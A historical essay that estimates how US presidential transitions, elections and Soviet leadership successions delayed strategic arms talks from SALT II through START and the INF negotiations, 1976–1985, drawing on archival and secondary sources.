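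The White House knew the Soviet position, however. William Hyland, an official who had sat in on Kissinger's meeting with Brezhnev in January 1976, was with Vance in Moscow. The Soviet ambassador had also given a clear warning. Dobrynin's *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977) records that Vance described both offers to him on 21 March. Dobrynin replied that neither gave a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive one looked worse. Vance said that the new administration did not feel fully committed to its predecessor's approach. He also said the position was not yet final, so there was still time to change it.

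### Why Brezhnev refused

Vance expected the Soviets to study the offer for a day, then return with objections and perhaps a counterproposal. On the evening of 30 March, Brezhnev rejected it outright. Vance wrote in his memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, that Brezhnev called the American position "unconstructive and one-sided" and harmful to Soviet security.

The uneven cuts largely explain this. The proposal also allowed cruise missiles with ranges of up to 2,500 kilometres on ships and on land, where the Soviets wanted a limit of 600. The fallback offer would have deferred the question, which was no better for Moscow. Gromyko told Vance that once a country has developed and deployed a weapon, limiting it becomes many times harder and sometimes impossible. The history of MIRVs since 1969 supported his argument.

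But the Soviets were also angry that Carter had set aside a bargain they had already made concessions to reach. They told his administration privately that Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get the Vladivostok accord, according to Miller, who cites Talbott and presents this as a Soviet claim. The claim was useful in negotiations and nobody outside the Politburo could check it, but the Soviets could point to real concessions. Brezhnev had accepted equal ceilings without counting American nuclear forces in Europe. In July 1975 Gromyko had offered to count every missile of any type that had been tested with MIRVs, even once, provided the two sides settled the cruise missile question. He reminded Vance that Kissinger had called this a major concession.

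Gromyko asked what would stop the next American government from throwing a new agreement "into the bin" as easily as this one had discarded the last. He also asked whether Moscow had conceded too much on American forces in Europe and should reopen the subject. When a new president discards the parts of a bargain he dislikes, he gives the other side a reason to do the same, and the talks can end up further behind than when he took office.

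Oyos adds two reasons for the refusal. First, Carter had made his proposals public before sending them to Moscow. The Soviets were used to receiving proposals in confidence and suspected propaganda. Second, he had criticised the Soviet record on human rights and written to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident. Brezhnev resented the letter, but Carter maintained that there was no evidence of a connection with SALT, and noted that Brezhnev had raised human rights and weapons in separate meetings.

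These irritants probably made the refusal harsher, but it would have come without them. Carter wrote in his memoirs that Brezhnev's main objection, in a letter of 25 February, was to the deeper cuts. Dobrynin's criticism on 21 March was also about the weapons and the departure from earlier work. Carter came to a similar view within a few days, telling reporters that the Soviets had apparently not been ready for such a radical change (Carter and Vance 1977, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*).

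### The way back

The break was short. Before Vance left Moscow, the two governments agreed that he and Gromyko would meet again in May. Carter at first promised to "hang tough", but on 7 April a White House committee decided to play down the coming meeting and describe SALT as a long process. The National Security Archive's *SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow* (1977) records that the committee also proposed sending the delegation back to Geneva under its new chief, Paul Warnke.

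Vance changed his method as well. When he met Gromyko in Geneva on 18 May, he suggested that they think aloud before anyone presented a formal proposal. He then outlined a treaty to last until 1985, a two-year interim agreement, and a statement of principles for the next round of talks. The treaty would cover what the two sides could settle, and the interim agreement would give the harder questions a temporary answer. Gromyko wanted a single treaty and complained that three documents had suddenly replaced one. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, by the last meeting, on 20 May, he had accepted a treaty and a protocol (a shorter agreement attached to it), but not the statement of principles. He also said that much hard work remained.

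Filling in this structure took until the autumn. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, Brzezinski told Carter that officials had met on 30 August to look at ways of repackaging the American position. Gromyko held talks in Washington on 22 and 23 September and saw Carter on the second day. On 3 November Vance testified to the Senate about the proposed agreement. Later that month, with the two sides sharing a design but still negotiating the numbers, the White House told its delegation to seek a ceiling as near as possible to 2,160 launchers and to accept 2,200. Brzezinski sent this guidance to the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence.

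The recovery took 51 days if it ended with the treaty and protocol in May, and 177 days if it ended with Gromyko's visit to Washington. The later date is a better marker of a working framework, because in May the two ministers had agreed only on the form of the documents, but its exact day is uncertain.

### How much the election cost

When Gromyko met Vance in March 1977, he claimed that the remaining issues could have been settled at least a year earlier. He meant on Soviet terms, but the treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 lends the claim some support. According to Oyos, the Soviets promised not to use the Backfire as an intercontinental weapon, while the Americans accepted a 600-kilometre limit on cruise missiles and a three-year halt in deployment. On these two disputes, the result was close to what Brezhnev had offered Kissinger in January 1976. The United States did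 gain from the extra time, since its restraint on cruise missiles was temporary and the overall ceiling was lower than at Vladivostok.

Between Kissinger's meeting in the Kremlin and the signature, 1,244 days passed.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 1976 – 20 January 1977 | 365 | Pentagon opposition, Soviet rejection, election year |
| 20 January – 30 March 1977 | 69 | Carter's review and proposals |
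| 30 March – 23 September 1977 | 177 | Recovery from the rejection |
| 23 September 1977 – 18 June 1979 | 633 | Bargaining over the remaining terms |

Miller wrote that Ford's decision contributed to a delay of several years. It was only one cause, since more than half of that time came after Carter and the Soviets had returned to a common framework. Some of this later delay had nothing to do with elections. Oyos notes, for example, that the Soviets stalled the talks to show their displeasure when the United States recognised Communist China in December 1978. Missile technology also kept changing, and negotiators would have had to write rules for it even if they had started earlier.

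The case for blaming the 1976 delay on disputes over weapons is strong. The Pentagon had resisted limits on cruise missiles well before Reagan threatened Ford, and Brezhnev turned down the February offer. But Ford could have chosen Kissinger's compromise, and the election made that much riskier politically. Without a challenger, he might have overruled Rumsfeld and got a treaty that year, or he might have failed in the Senate. The election could therefore have delayed a treaty by anything from nothing to about ten months, the time between Brezhnev's refusal in March and the end of Ford's term. A delay between these extremes seems most likely, because the Pentagon's objections would have taken time to overcome in any year.

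The delay caused by the change of president is easier to estimate. If Ford had won, he would probably have gone back to the Vladivostok terms in January 1977, with Kissinger or someone like him in charge. Carter needed until late May to get the Soviets to agree on the form of a treaty and until about September to restore a working framework, so the change of president added roughly four to eight months. The formal review took only two of those months, and a longer one might have saved time if Carter had used it to find out which of his ideas the Soviets could accept.

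## From Carter to Reagan: three years without strategic arms talks, 1979–1982

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979, and the two countries did not begin negotiating on strategic weapons again until 29 June 1982. Carter was president for 582 of the 1,107 days in between. He planned to begin SALT III talks once the Senate had approved the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it, so he never had a date for new talks.

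### The treaty stalls in the Senate

Carter needed 67 senators to approve the treaty, and public support for it was falling well before the crises that were later blamed. *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance* (Platt, 1982) cites NBC News and Associated Press polls in which support fell from 72 per cent in April 1979 to 50 per cent in July and 43 per cent in September.

At the end of August 1979, Frank Church, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, announced that the Soviet Union had a combat brigade in Cuba. He thought the Senate was unlikely to approve SALT II while the troops stayed. Soviet soldiers had been on the island since the early 1960s, but Church faced a hard re-election race in Idaho. The dispute took up weeks that the treaty's supporters had hoped to spend winning votes. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Early in January 1980, ten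 months before the election, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside.

Opponents thought SALT II had failed on its merits. Many supporters, including Brzezinski, blamed Soviet conduct abroad. He described SALT as "buried in the sands of Ogaden", a part of Ethiopia where the Soviets had intervened. Platt, a Rand Corporation analyst, put much of the blame on how Carter sold the treaty. Carter's officials had presented it as a modest step towards a better SALT III, which drew attention to its faults and put off even senators who favoured arms control. Platt believed better handling might have got the treaty through. That is hard to test, but the early fall in the polls supports his view that the treaty was in trouble before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

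None of these causes was a change of leader, although Church's position suggests that the coming election had some effect. The failure to ratify SALT II made the election more important, because Reagan, who called the treaty "fatally flawed", could drop it as president without having to withdraw from an agreement in force.

### Rearmament first

Reagan believed that the United States had accepted an unequal bargain because it was negotiating from weakness. As Wrenn (1982) explained in *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, a briefing for Congress, Reagan concluded that the country should strengthen its forces first and treat arms control as secondary. He remained open to talks once the United States had begun to repair its position.

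His officials kept to that order. In the first weeks, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Dobrynin that he wanted to see some Soviet restraint and then settle standards of international conduct. They could discuss practical subjects such as arms control only after that, according to Haig's *Memorandum From Secretary of State Haig to President Reagan*.

On 17 February Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, proposed a public position for the administration to hold until it finished its promised review. His memorandum is in the Reagan Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*, a folder of White House papers. Lord wrote that SALT could not restart in the near future, and that progress would depend on rebuilding American strategic forces and on Soviet respect for international law. He wanted to leave the administration as free as possible to reconsider its policy, but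 he had already decided, before the review reached any findings, that the talks should wait.

The administration also postponed a meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed how they were carrying out existing agreements. The meeting was tentatively set for 25 March. Haig asked Reagan to move it to 27 May because he saw no sense in attending the first formal meeting on SALT without a well-considered position. Two officials on the National Security Council staff objected that American delegates were already gathering in Geneva. They suggested making a short statement of American complaints in March and holding a special session a few months later. They reported that even hardliners at the Pentagon opposed the postponement, but Haig got his way. The change of government clearly caused this 63-day delay, though the commission did not negotiate new agreements.

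Vacancies added to the slow start. The White House passed over its first choice to run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Eugene Rostow did not take charge until the summer. In July Haig was still talking about appointing an ambassador to lead the INF talks. But vacancies can't have been the main obstacle, because the same understaffed government met its deadline for the INF talks.

### A date for the allies

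The INF talks had a deadline because America's allies insisted on one. In December 1979 NATO decided both to deploy 572 new American missiles in Europe and to seek limits on such weapons. It was responding to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe. Protest against the American missiles was growing in Western Europe, and allied governments needed to show that they were trying to negotiate.

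Reagan's advisers disagreed about how far to meet the European allies' demands for arms talks. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that national security adviser Richard Allen and his aides warned against giving in to European "blackmail". At a meeting on 30 April 1981, Haig said that European leaders could not keep domestic support for the missiles without a specific date for talks. Frank Carlucci, speaking for the Pentagon, accepted talks in principle but wanted the allies first to agree on the Soviet threat and on what weapons NATO needed. Reagan said he saw little difference between the two positions. According to the Office of the Historian, a directive the next day committed the government to begin talks by the end of the year, based on studies of the threat and NATO's needs, while preparations to deploy the missiles stayed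 on schedule.

The allies requested the studies a few days later in Rome, and NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group High Level Group Reports* (1981) show that officials circulated the results in October. The talks opened on 30 November, within the mid-November to mid-December period Haig had announced in July.

Haig made no such promise about strategic weapons. A newspaper report from the Rome meeting, *'No S.A.L.T. rush'*, quotes him as saying he did not foresee talks on them resuming "in the immediate future".

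The Soviets presented themselves as ready to negotiate. In June Gromyko complained of governments that talked endlessly about negotiations while doing nothing to begin them. He proposed that both sides stop adding medium-range missiles in Europe while they negotiated. Haig fairly objected that this would freeze NATO's programme before it had started and leave the Soviets with hundreds of SS-20s. He said that the SS-20 force had more than doubled since the beginning of 1980 and had 750 warheads in place. Moscow therefore had little to lose from a slow start to talks, at least until the American missiles arrived.

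### The opening of START

In his July speech, *Arms Control for the 1980s*, Haig said preparations for strategic talks were under way but had to take account of decisions Reagan would soon make on new missiles and bombers. The administration adopted the name START that summer. By 29 July Richard Pipes, a Soviet specialist at the White House, was writing to Rostow about arrangements for first discussions (*Preliminary START Discussions*, Pipes 1981). In December the Polish government imposed martial law, which would have made it awkward for any American president to announce talks with Moscow.

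At a National Security Council meeting on 25 March 1982, fourteen months after taking office, Reagan was still asking when it would be time to sit down and negotiate, according to a source note in the State Department's *Soviet Union, January 1981–January 1983*.

By then a movement to freeze all nuclear weapons was gaining support in the United States. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of START, Haig told Reagan in April that they needed a dramatic proposal "to reverse the momentum of the peace movement". Haig also thought it would help get the defence budget through Congress. Reagan presented a proposal at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May, and the talks opened 51 days later. Wrenn judged that the protests in Europe and America had probably played a significant part in getting the government to stop studying and start negotiating.

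Reagan proposed that each side cut its land-based and submarine missiles to 850, carrying 5,000 warheads in total, with no more than half of them on land. On the administration's figures, each side would give up about 2,400 warheads. But the Soviets would have to scrap 1,498 missiles and the Americans 746, and the Soviets would lose 3,000 warheads from their land-based force while the Americans lost none from theirs. A second phase would equalise throw weight, the payload the missiles could lift, at or below the American level. The Soviets would have to give up about seven million of their eleven million pounds of throw weight, and the Americans might not have to give up any.

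The two phases were reportedly a compromise among American agencies. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs wanted to limit throw weight from the start, while Haig wanted an opening offer closer to SALT, which he thought the Soviets would find easier to accept. When Reagan announced the proposal, his government admitted that it had not yet settled its position on verification or on spare missiles for reloading launchers.

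### What continued without talks

The United States and the Soviet Union informally observed SALT II's limits even though the treaty was not in force. Reagan promised not to "undercut" its terms as long as the Soviets showed similar restraint. This policy ended at the close of 1986, according to the Office of the Historian. The arrangement limited both arsenals somewhat but did not secure the cut of about 250 Soviet launchers that the treaty would have required.

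Much of the technical work also survived. SALT negotiators had agreed on many definitions and counting rules, which START could reuse. The new chief negotiators, Edward Rowny and Viktor Karpov, knew each other and the subject. The long break therefore set the talks back less than it would have otherwise.

Talks on conventional forces in Europe, which had begun in Vienna in 1973, also continued. In May 1981 a Soviet delegate there told an American that Moscow saw no reason to make another move until Washington's position became clearer. He may have been excusing Soviet inaction, since his government had its own reasons to hold back, but it is plausible that uncertainty about other arms talks made the Soviets more cautious in Vienna.

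### 314 days or 525

The new administration took 314 days to begin formal INF talks and 525 to begin START. The table divides the whole period.

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 1979 – 20 January 1981 | 582 | Senate debate, Afghanistan, election and transition |
| 20 January – 30 November 1981 | 314 | Policy review and preparation for INF talks |
| 30 November 1981 – 9 May 1982 | 160 | INF talks under way; START proposal still in preparation |
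| 9 May – 29 June 1982 | 51 | From the START proposal to the first session |

Reagan took 314 days to begin negotiating with the Soviets on nuclear missiles of any kind, close to Nixon's 301. He took 525 days, seven months longer, to open talks on strategic weapons. The 525-day figure is the better one to compare with Nixon's, because Nixon's talks were also on strategic weapons.

Carter's delegation had held preliminary INF talks with the Soviets in October 1980, and both governments had reasons to continue. If Carter had won re-election, the delegations might well have met again between February and May 1981. On that assumption, the change of president delayed the INF talks by about six to ten months.

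The estimate for strategic talks is much less certain. With SALT II stalled and Soviet troops still in Afghanistan, a re-elected Carter might have opened talks early in his second term, or might still have had none by June 1982. The change of president could have delayed talks by zero to about 17 months.

### Review or refusal

A government that is reviewing its policy has not yet decided what it wants from talks, and will probably be ready to negotiate once it has. A government may also refuse to negotiate because it does not want an agreement, or does not want one yet. Such a government can commission studies in the meantime, but finishing them will not make it start talks sooner.

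For a time, Reagan's government mainly refused to hold talks on strategic weapons. Within a month of taking office it had made them depend on rearmament and Soviet behaviour, and it finally opened them under public pressure, with parts of its position unfinished. But the agencies did carry out studies. In March 1981 they were working through a 190-page draft on Soviet compliance, and one official complained of endless interagency meetings. By that summer, officials were preparing for START.

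The INF case is harder to classify because the review ended on time but many officials expected the talks to fail. On 10 November 1981 the head of the CIA's arms control intelligence staff described a general consensus that no conceivable INF agreement was both "negotiable with the Soviets" and in the American interest. His memorandum, the CIA's *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), gives the main aims as keeping allied support for the missiles and persuading the public to blame Soviet intransigence.

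Eight days later Reagan announced the *zero option*, under which NATO would cancel its new missiles if the Soviets dismantled their SS-20s and older missiles of similar range. Wittner reports that Thomas Graham, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, later called this "a formula for stalemate". Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed it, recalled that his superior, Caspar Weinberger, had at first worried that the Soviets might accept.

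This is strong evidence that some of the people who shaped the offer did not want it to succeed, but it does not establish what Reagan wanted. The State Department and the arms control agency had wanted to tell the Soviets from the start that the United States would consider equal ceilings above zero. The magazine editors who republished Reagan's speech, *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons* (Reagan 1981), say that critics who dismissed the offer as propaganda were wrong. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated these missiles, but that shows only that the terms became acceptable later. In 1981 the Soviets would have had to give up hundreds of missiles in exchange for weapons that NATO had not yet deployed.

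Reagan's defenders can reasonably object that calling any of this lost time assumes an agreement was available and worth having. SALT II lacked the votes in the Senate, and according to a staff paper attached to Scowcroft's *Meeting with the National Security Council* (1989), its ceilings were higher than the forces each side had when negotiations began. Reagan's officials argued that the Soviets would accept real reductions only when they faced an expensive American build-up. If they were right, talks in early 1981 would have produced nothing or another treaty of the kind Reagan's voters had rejected.

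Critics suspected that START was a ruse to quiet the protests while the United States rearmed. They also feared that the build-up would strengthen the Soviet military's demands for more weapons. *Negotiating Primacy* offers some support for the suspicion of a ruse, arguing that the United States used START throughout the 1980s to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. But it treats the final treaty as a success for that policy. If this account is right, Reagan sought the same advantage by negotiating as he had by waiting, and the date the talks opened is weaker evidence of his willingness to compromise than it seems.

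Voters gave Reagan a clearer mandate to drop SALT II than to postpone its replacement. In a Harris poll soon after the election, 64 per cent agreed with him that the United States should scrap the treaty and start negotiating again, though Platt cautions that some of them may have been rallying behind a new president. In another poll in late 1980, 83 per cent called it vital for the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to limit nuclear arms. By early 1981 about half the public also wanted military superiority over the Soviet Union and more spending on defence. Many Americans evidently wanted both the build-up and a new agreement, but the pollsters did not ask them which should come first.

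## Three Soviet successions and the suspended talks, 1982–1985

The START talks had been under way for 134 days when Leonid Brezhnev died on 10 November 1982. Two more Soviet leaders died in the next 28 months, and for more than half of that time the two governments held no talks on limiting their nuclear weapons. The Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks on 23 November 1983, and Moscow suspended START on 8 December. The negotiators did not meet again until 12 March 1985, after a gap of 475 days for INF and 460 for START, or about 15 months each.

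| Leader | Took office | Signs of illness | Died | Nuclear talks when he died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev | 1964 | Seriously ill in March 1982 | 10 November 1982 | INF and START both under way |
| Andropov | 12 November 1982 | Out of public view after 18 August 1983 | 9 February 1984 | Both suspended |
| Chernenko | 13 February 1984 | Already ill in November 1983 | 10 March 1985 | Due to open two days later |

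Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko were all ill well before they died. *The End of the Brezhnev Era* (Duch, 1984) traces the contest to succeed Brezhnev to early 1982, when Mikhail Suslov, a long-serving power broker in the party, died and Brezhnev's health failed. On 5 November 1983 Andropov missed the Kremlin assembly for the anniversary of the revolution, which no party leader had missed in at least twenty years, and the American embassy concluded that he was gravely ill. Later that month Richard Burt, the State Department's senior official for Europe, reviewed the possible successors in *Information Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State* and noted that Chernenko was ill too. The Soviet Union had a sick leader, or none, for the 570 days from Andropov's last public appearance to Chernenko's death.

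### Who made the decisions

These men needed the Politburo's approval for any important change in arms control policy. The Politburo normally met once a week and took up three or four major questions in about four hours. Officials coordinated the papers in advance, and the members mostly discussed whether to adopt the proposals in them. They seldom voted, and they often put off new points until their staffs had studied them. This account comes from a CIA assessment of April 1982, filed in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Leadership Transition CPPG (Crisis Pre-Planning Group)* (1982).

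The Defense Council, a smaller body of about six senior politicians and commanders, worked out the main decisions on arms control. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a CIA paper on how the council operated (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (McFarlane)*, 1984). The General Staff, which directed the armed forces, served as the council's secretariat. The Foreign Ministry, the defence industry's commission and the party's own staffs sent their information and proposals through the General Staff. Civilian experts could advise Soviet leaders but had no access to the details of military plans. The generals therefore had a strong influence on policy, whoever led the party.

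The other two central figures, defence minister Dmitri Ustinov and foreign minister Gromyko, had both supported Andropov against Chernenko in 1982. The CIA's *USSR Monthly Review* (1983) judged that Andropov would need both men for any major change in the Soviet negotiating position.

A compromise that failed in the summer of 1982 shows how much influence the military had. On 16 July the chief INF negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, took a walk in the woods during a break in the Geneva talks. Nitze suggested, on his own initiative, that each side have 75 launchers in Europe, the Soviets for SS-20s and the Americans for cruise missiles. The Soviets could keep another 90 SS-20s in Asia. NATO would give up the Pershing II, which the Soviets considered the more dangerous of its two new missiles.

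According to *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov*, a study published in Russia, the marshals fiercely opposed this plan and the Politburo never discussed it. Andropov was interested when Kvitsinsky described it to him, but after speaking to the military he called Kvitsinsky naive. Washington did not approve the plan either.

Gromyko, Ustinov and the General Staff provided continuity when the party leader was too ill to work. Burt thought Andropov's illness had made the two ministers "more indispensable than ever".

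### Andropov's offers and the walkout

The succession of November 1982 did not interrupt either set of talks. CIA analysts expected Andropov to be more active abroad than Brezhnev had been in his last years, and he soon made new proposals. On 21 December he offered to cut Soviet medium-range launchers in Europe to the number that Britain and France had, if NATO cancelled its new missiles. Equal launcher numbers would still have left the Soviets with many more warheads than the British and French, because each SS-20 carried three, and SS-20s stationed east of the Urals could still reach Western Europe. In March 1985, Time's *Soviets* concluded that Andropov had changed the presentation of the hard line without softening it.

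During 1983 the Soviets turned from offers to threats. In April Ustinov warned that countries which accepted the American missiles risked a devastating nuclear strike. In June Andropov said the Soviet Union would respond to the missiles by ending its moratorium on new SS-20s in Europe and might move shorter-range missiles closer to NATO. Relations worsened in September, when Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner. That month Vladimir Kryuchkov, deputy head of the KGB, told the East German security minister that some comrades were asking whether it made sense to keep negotiating. The minister replied that they had to continue. On 24 October the Soviet defence ministry announced it would station missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

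The West German parliament approved the American missiles in November, the first ones arrived, and the Soviet delegation left the INF talks. Two weeks later Moscow suspended START. This shocked its own delegation, which had advised suspending only the INF talks while the government assessed the situation. Moscow also broke off the Vienna talks on conventional forces.

### Could a paralysed leadership explain the gap?

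Some American specialists already doubted that anyone in Moscow could make a deal. In the autumn of 1983 Dmitri Simes of the Carnegie Endowment argued that a missile agreement required a leader who could take chances. "We do not have a negotiating partner in the Kremlin," he said in Time's *Soviet Union*. The reference work American Foreign Relations goes further and attributes the walkout to a paralysis that began in Brezhnev's last years. Earlier Soviet history gives this view some support. The CIA assessment of April 1982 found that the three previous successions had taken about five years on average to settle, and that the leadership often had trouble with complex decisions during those periods.

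But the Soviets left the talks deliberately, after hinting for weeks that they would, so paralysis is a poor explanation for the walkout. *American Foreign Relations* also argues that once West Germany had approved the missiles, Soviet leaders had to carry out their threat or lose credibility, which would have been just as true under a healthy leader. A week before the walkout, Burt thought the Soviets might well obstruct arms control for some time after the missiles arrived, and his reasoning did not depend on whether Andropov recovered.

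Meeting dates are a better test of whether the successions disrupted Soviet diplomacy. Unlike Bush in 1989, the new Soviet leaders did not cancel or postpone meetings. The INF and START talks continued after Brezhnev's death. In January 1984 Shultz, the American secretary of state, and Gromyko agreed to resume the Vienna talks in March, and Chernenko's government kept to that after Andropov died in February. American and Soviet officials also met that February to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1985 the new Geneva talks opened on schedule, two days after Chernenko died.

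Soviet policy on the missiles also stayed much the same under all three leaders. The CIA paper of March 1984 concluded that Chernenko's approach to the United States reflected a Politburo decision made before Andropov's death. After Chernenko took over, Soviet officials briefly stopped repeating their demand that NATO withdraw its new missiles, which suggested that they might become more flexible, but they had resumed it by March.

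This continuity is weaker evidence than it appears, because leaders too weak to agree on a new policy would also have kept the old one. A British diplomat quoted in Time's *End of a Shadow Regime* said that Moscow's instinct in uncertain times was to continue existing policies and interpret them "somewhat harder" until the new leadership was secure. The CIA analysts admitted that they had little evidence about power relationships or individual opinions inside the Politburo.

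The Soviet leadership's change of course under Chernenko is stronger evidence against paralysis. In June 1984 the Soviets proposed new talks on space weapons. In November, when Chernenko was in poor health, they agreed to negotiate on nuclear weapons again even though the American missiles were still in Europe.

The suspension of START is harder to judge. The Soviets had a clear reason to leave the INF talks, but their own negotiators saw no need to stop the strategic talks too. A healthier leader might have listened to them, but Andropov had never overruled the military on a major arms control question, even when he was well. There is little reason to think he would have done so in December 1983.

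According to the study published in Russia, Andropov also believed that agreement with the Americans was impossible while Reagan was in the White House. If Andropov had recovered, he is very unlikely to have returned to the talks sooner than Chernenko did, and he might have stayed away after Reagan was re-elected, so his death may have saved time.

The handover can plausibly explain, at most, the 141 days between Andropov's death and the June offer. The successions therefore delayed the talks by between zero and five months. The low end is much more likely, because the June offer failed for reasons unrelated to Andropov's death.

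### The American election

Moscow had another reason to wait in 1984. If the talks resumed and went well before the November election, Reagan could tell voters that his firmness had worked. The CIA paper reported that the Soviets were reluctant to help him in this way. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, thought they would probably wait and hope that one of the leading Democrats, Walter Mondale or Gary Hart, would win. Kenneth Adelman, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, also expected them to wait for the vote.

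The election also gave the Soviets some reason to hurry. Edward Rowny, the chief START negotiator, predicted that they would return to the talks by June because they could get better terms from a candidate than from a re-elected president with four years ahead of him. Shultz (1984), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*, saw both incentives. He also attributed Soviet toughness to their political defeat over the missiles, which would take time to absorb, and to their still unsettled leadership.

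The Soviets lost little militarily by waiting. They were developing several new missiles and bombers, and the CIA thought these programmes would let them compete with or without an agreement. The American deployment was also gradual. NATO planned 572 missiles, but Adelman calculated that it would have only 236 warheads in place at the end of 1985.

Most of this is American guesswork about Soviet motives, and one episode only partly fits it. On 29 June 1984 the Soviets proposed talks in Vienna on space weapons, to begin in September, at the height of the US presidential campaign. They mainly wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile-defence research programme Reagan had announced in March 1983. Reagan's government accepted but said it would also bring up offensive nuclear weapons at the talks.

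In a note reproduced in the State Department's *June 1984–October 1984*, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam wrote that Weinberger, and probably Reagan, would not agree to negotiate on SDI, and that the Soviets were unlikely to discuss offensive weapons without some movement on it. In late July Chernenko wrote that the American position made the talks impossible.

The Soviet proposal to hold talks in September is hard to reconcile with a determination to deny Reagan any success before the election. The Soviets may have expected him to refuse and take the blame, or hoped that he would concede something on SDI to win votes. The second possibility fits the CIA's view that they were seeking the largest concessions they could get before November. In either case, the dispute over SDI would have been an obstacle even without an election.

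The strongest evidence that Moscow was waiting is how quickly it moved after the US election. In mid-October Chernenko told the *Washington Post* that talks could resume if Washington proved its sincerity with a concession on at least one major issue. A Soviet text in UN records, apparently from the same interview, again described the American missiles in Europe as an obstacle. Reagan won the election on 6 November.

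Two days later NZPA-AP's *U.S.-Russia for N-talks* quoted an American official as saying that there were no plans for high-level contacts on arms control beyond a meeting about the spread of nuclear weapons. On 17 November Chernenko proposed new negotiations. The proposal surprised even the keenest supporters of détente in the State Department, according to the conservative Heritage Foundation's paper *Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks*.

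The election could have delayed the talks by as much as nine months, the time from Chernenko's accession to the vote. The delay could also have been very short, if the missiles and SDI would have kept the Soviets away until late 1984 anyway. Because the Soviets made their approach so soon after the vote in November, a delay of a few months is more likely than none. Counting only changes of president would miss this delay, since the election did not replace the president.

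### How Washington treated the successions

American officials could not predict who would be in charge in Moscow a few months later. In November 1983 Burt proposed making the American position so clear and consistent that any Soviet leader would understand it. He recommended a presidential speech on relations with Moscow, which Reagan gave on 16 January 1984, and more diplomacy through Gromyko and Dobrynin. He also wanted to reach younger Soviet politicians, because contenders for the leadership would be tempted to take positions on whether the United States was worth dealing with.

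After Andropov died, the State Department sent the White House a draft letter to his successor before knowing who that would be. Its executive secretary, Charles Hill, sent the draft on 11 February 1984 for Vice President George Bush to deliver (Hill 1984, *Letter to New Soviet Leader*). The Central Committee elected Chernenko two days later, and Bush handed him the letter the next day. On 2 March, according to the State Department's *February 1984–June 1984*, Reagan wrote in his diary that the time had come to meet Chernenko, "along about July". Reagan never met Chernenko or Andropov.

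Reagan's advisers disagreed about whether to tempt the Soviets back with new offers. Time reported in February that some State Department officials saw the succession as a chance to move the American START proposal closer to the Soviet position. The Pentagon did not want to reward Moscow for walking out, and some there suspected that the Soviet leadership was too disorganized to negotiate.

Reagan received the argument before a National Security Council meeting on 27 March. Shultz accepted that a breakthrough was unlikely but wanted to keep preparing possible new steps on START and INF, so that the president could use them if the Soviets showed interest. He wrote that simply defending the existing record was the strategy most convenient for Moscow and would also encourage the European allies to start their own initiatives.

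Weinberger replied that a new framework for START would probably resemble SALT II, the treaty Reagan had campaigned against. He wanted Reagan to defend his record openly and blame the Soviets for the walkout. Democrats were running television campaign advertisements that called Reagan the first president since Kennedy without nuclear arms talks under way, and Weinberger worried that a late defence would look weak.

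Other officials offered compromises. Adelman proposed that the United States halt its missile deployments in Europe at the end of 1985 if the Soviets had by then cut their SS-20s there to a comparable level. His plan did not require the Soviets to return to the talks. Rowny suggested trading limits on American bombers and cruise missiles for cuts in Soviet ballistic missiles, and hoped by the autumn to agree on guidelines, as Ford had done at Vladivostok. McFarlane advised Reagan not to endorse any specific initiative until officials had studied them all.

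The succession gave both camps an argument, but neither relied on it much. Weinberger doubted that Chernenko was likely to be more accommodating before the election. Shultz thought Soviet policy was not yet settled and that it would be a mistake to assume either movement or deadlock. The Americans had their own reasons for caution in an election year, and would have had them even if Andropov had lived.

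According to the quotation site Quotewise, Reagan said he made little progress for more than five years because "the Soviet leaders kept dying on me". He must have said this after March 1985, when he had been president for only four years. His diary is a better guide to what he thought at the time. On 11 March 1985, the day the Soviets announced Chernenko's death, he wrote that he had gone to their embassy to sign the book of condolence and that it was "my 3rd such trip". The Office of the Historian reproduces the entry, along with Dobrynin's recollection that Reagan told him he hoped to come next time on a happier occasion.

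The remark is partly true, since Reagan never had a settled partner in Moscow between late 1982 and early 1985. But Brezhnev was alive for the first 22 months of Reagan's presidency, and Reagan's own government put off strategic talks for most of that time.

### The return to Geneva

Reagan and Chernenko approached each other at almost the same time in November 1984. Reagan proposed on 16 November that each leader appoint a trusted representative to develop specific proposals, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze. Chernenko's letter is dated the next day. In a reply that Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff prepared, Reagan credited Chernenko with proposing the new negotiations. Just before the two governments announced the agreement on 22 November, Reagan also wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, that the Soviets had suggested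 a meeting between Gromyko and Shultz in January (Reagan, 1984).

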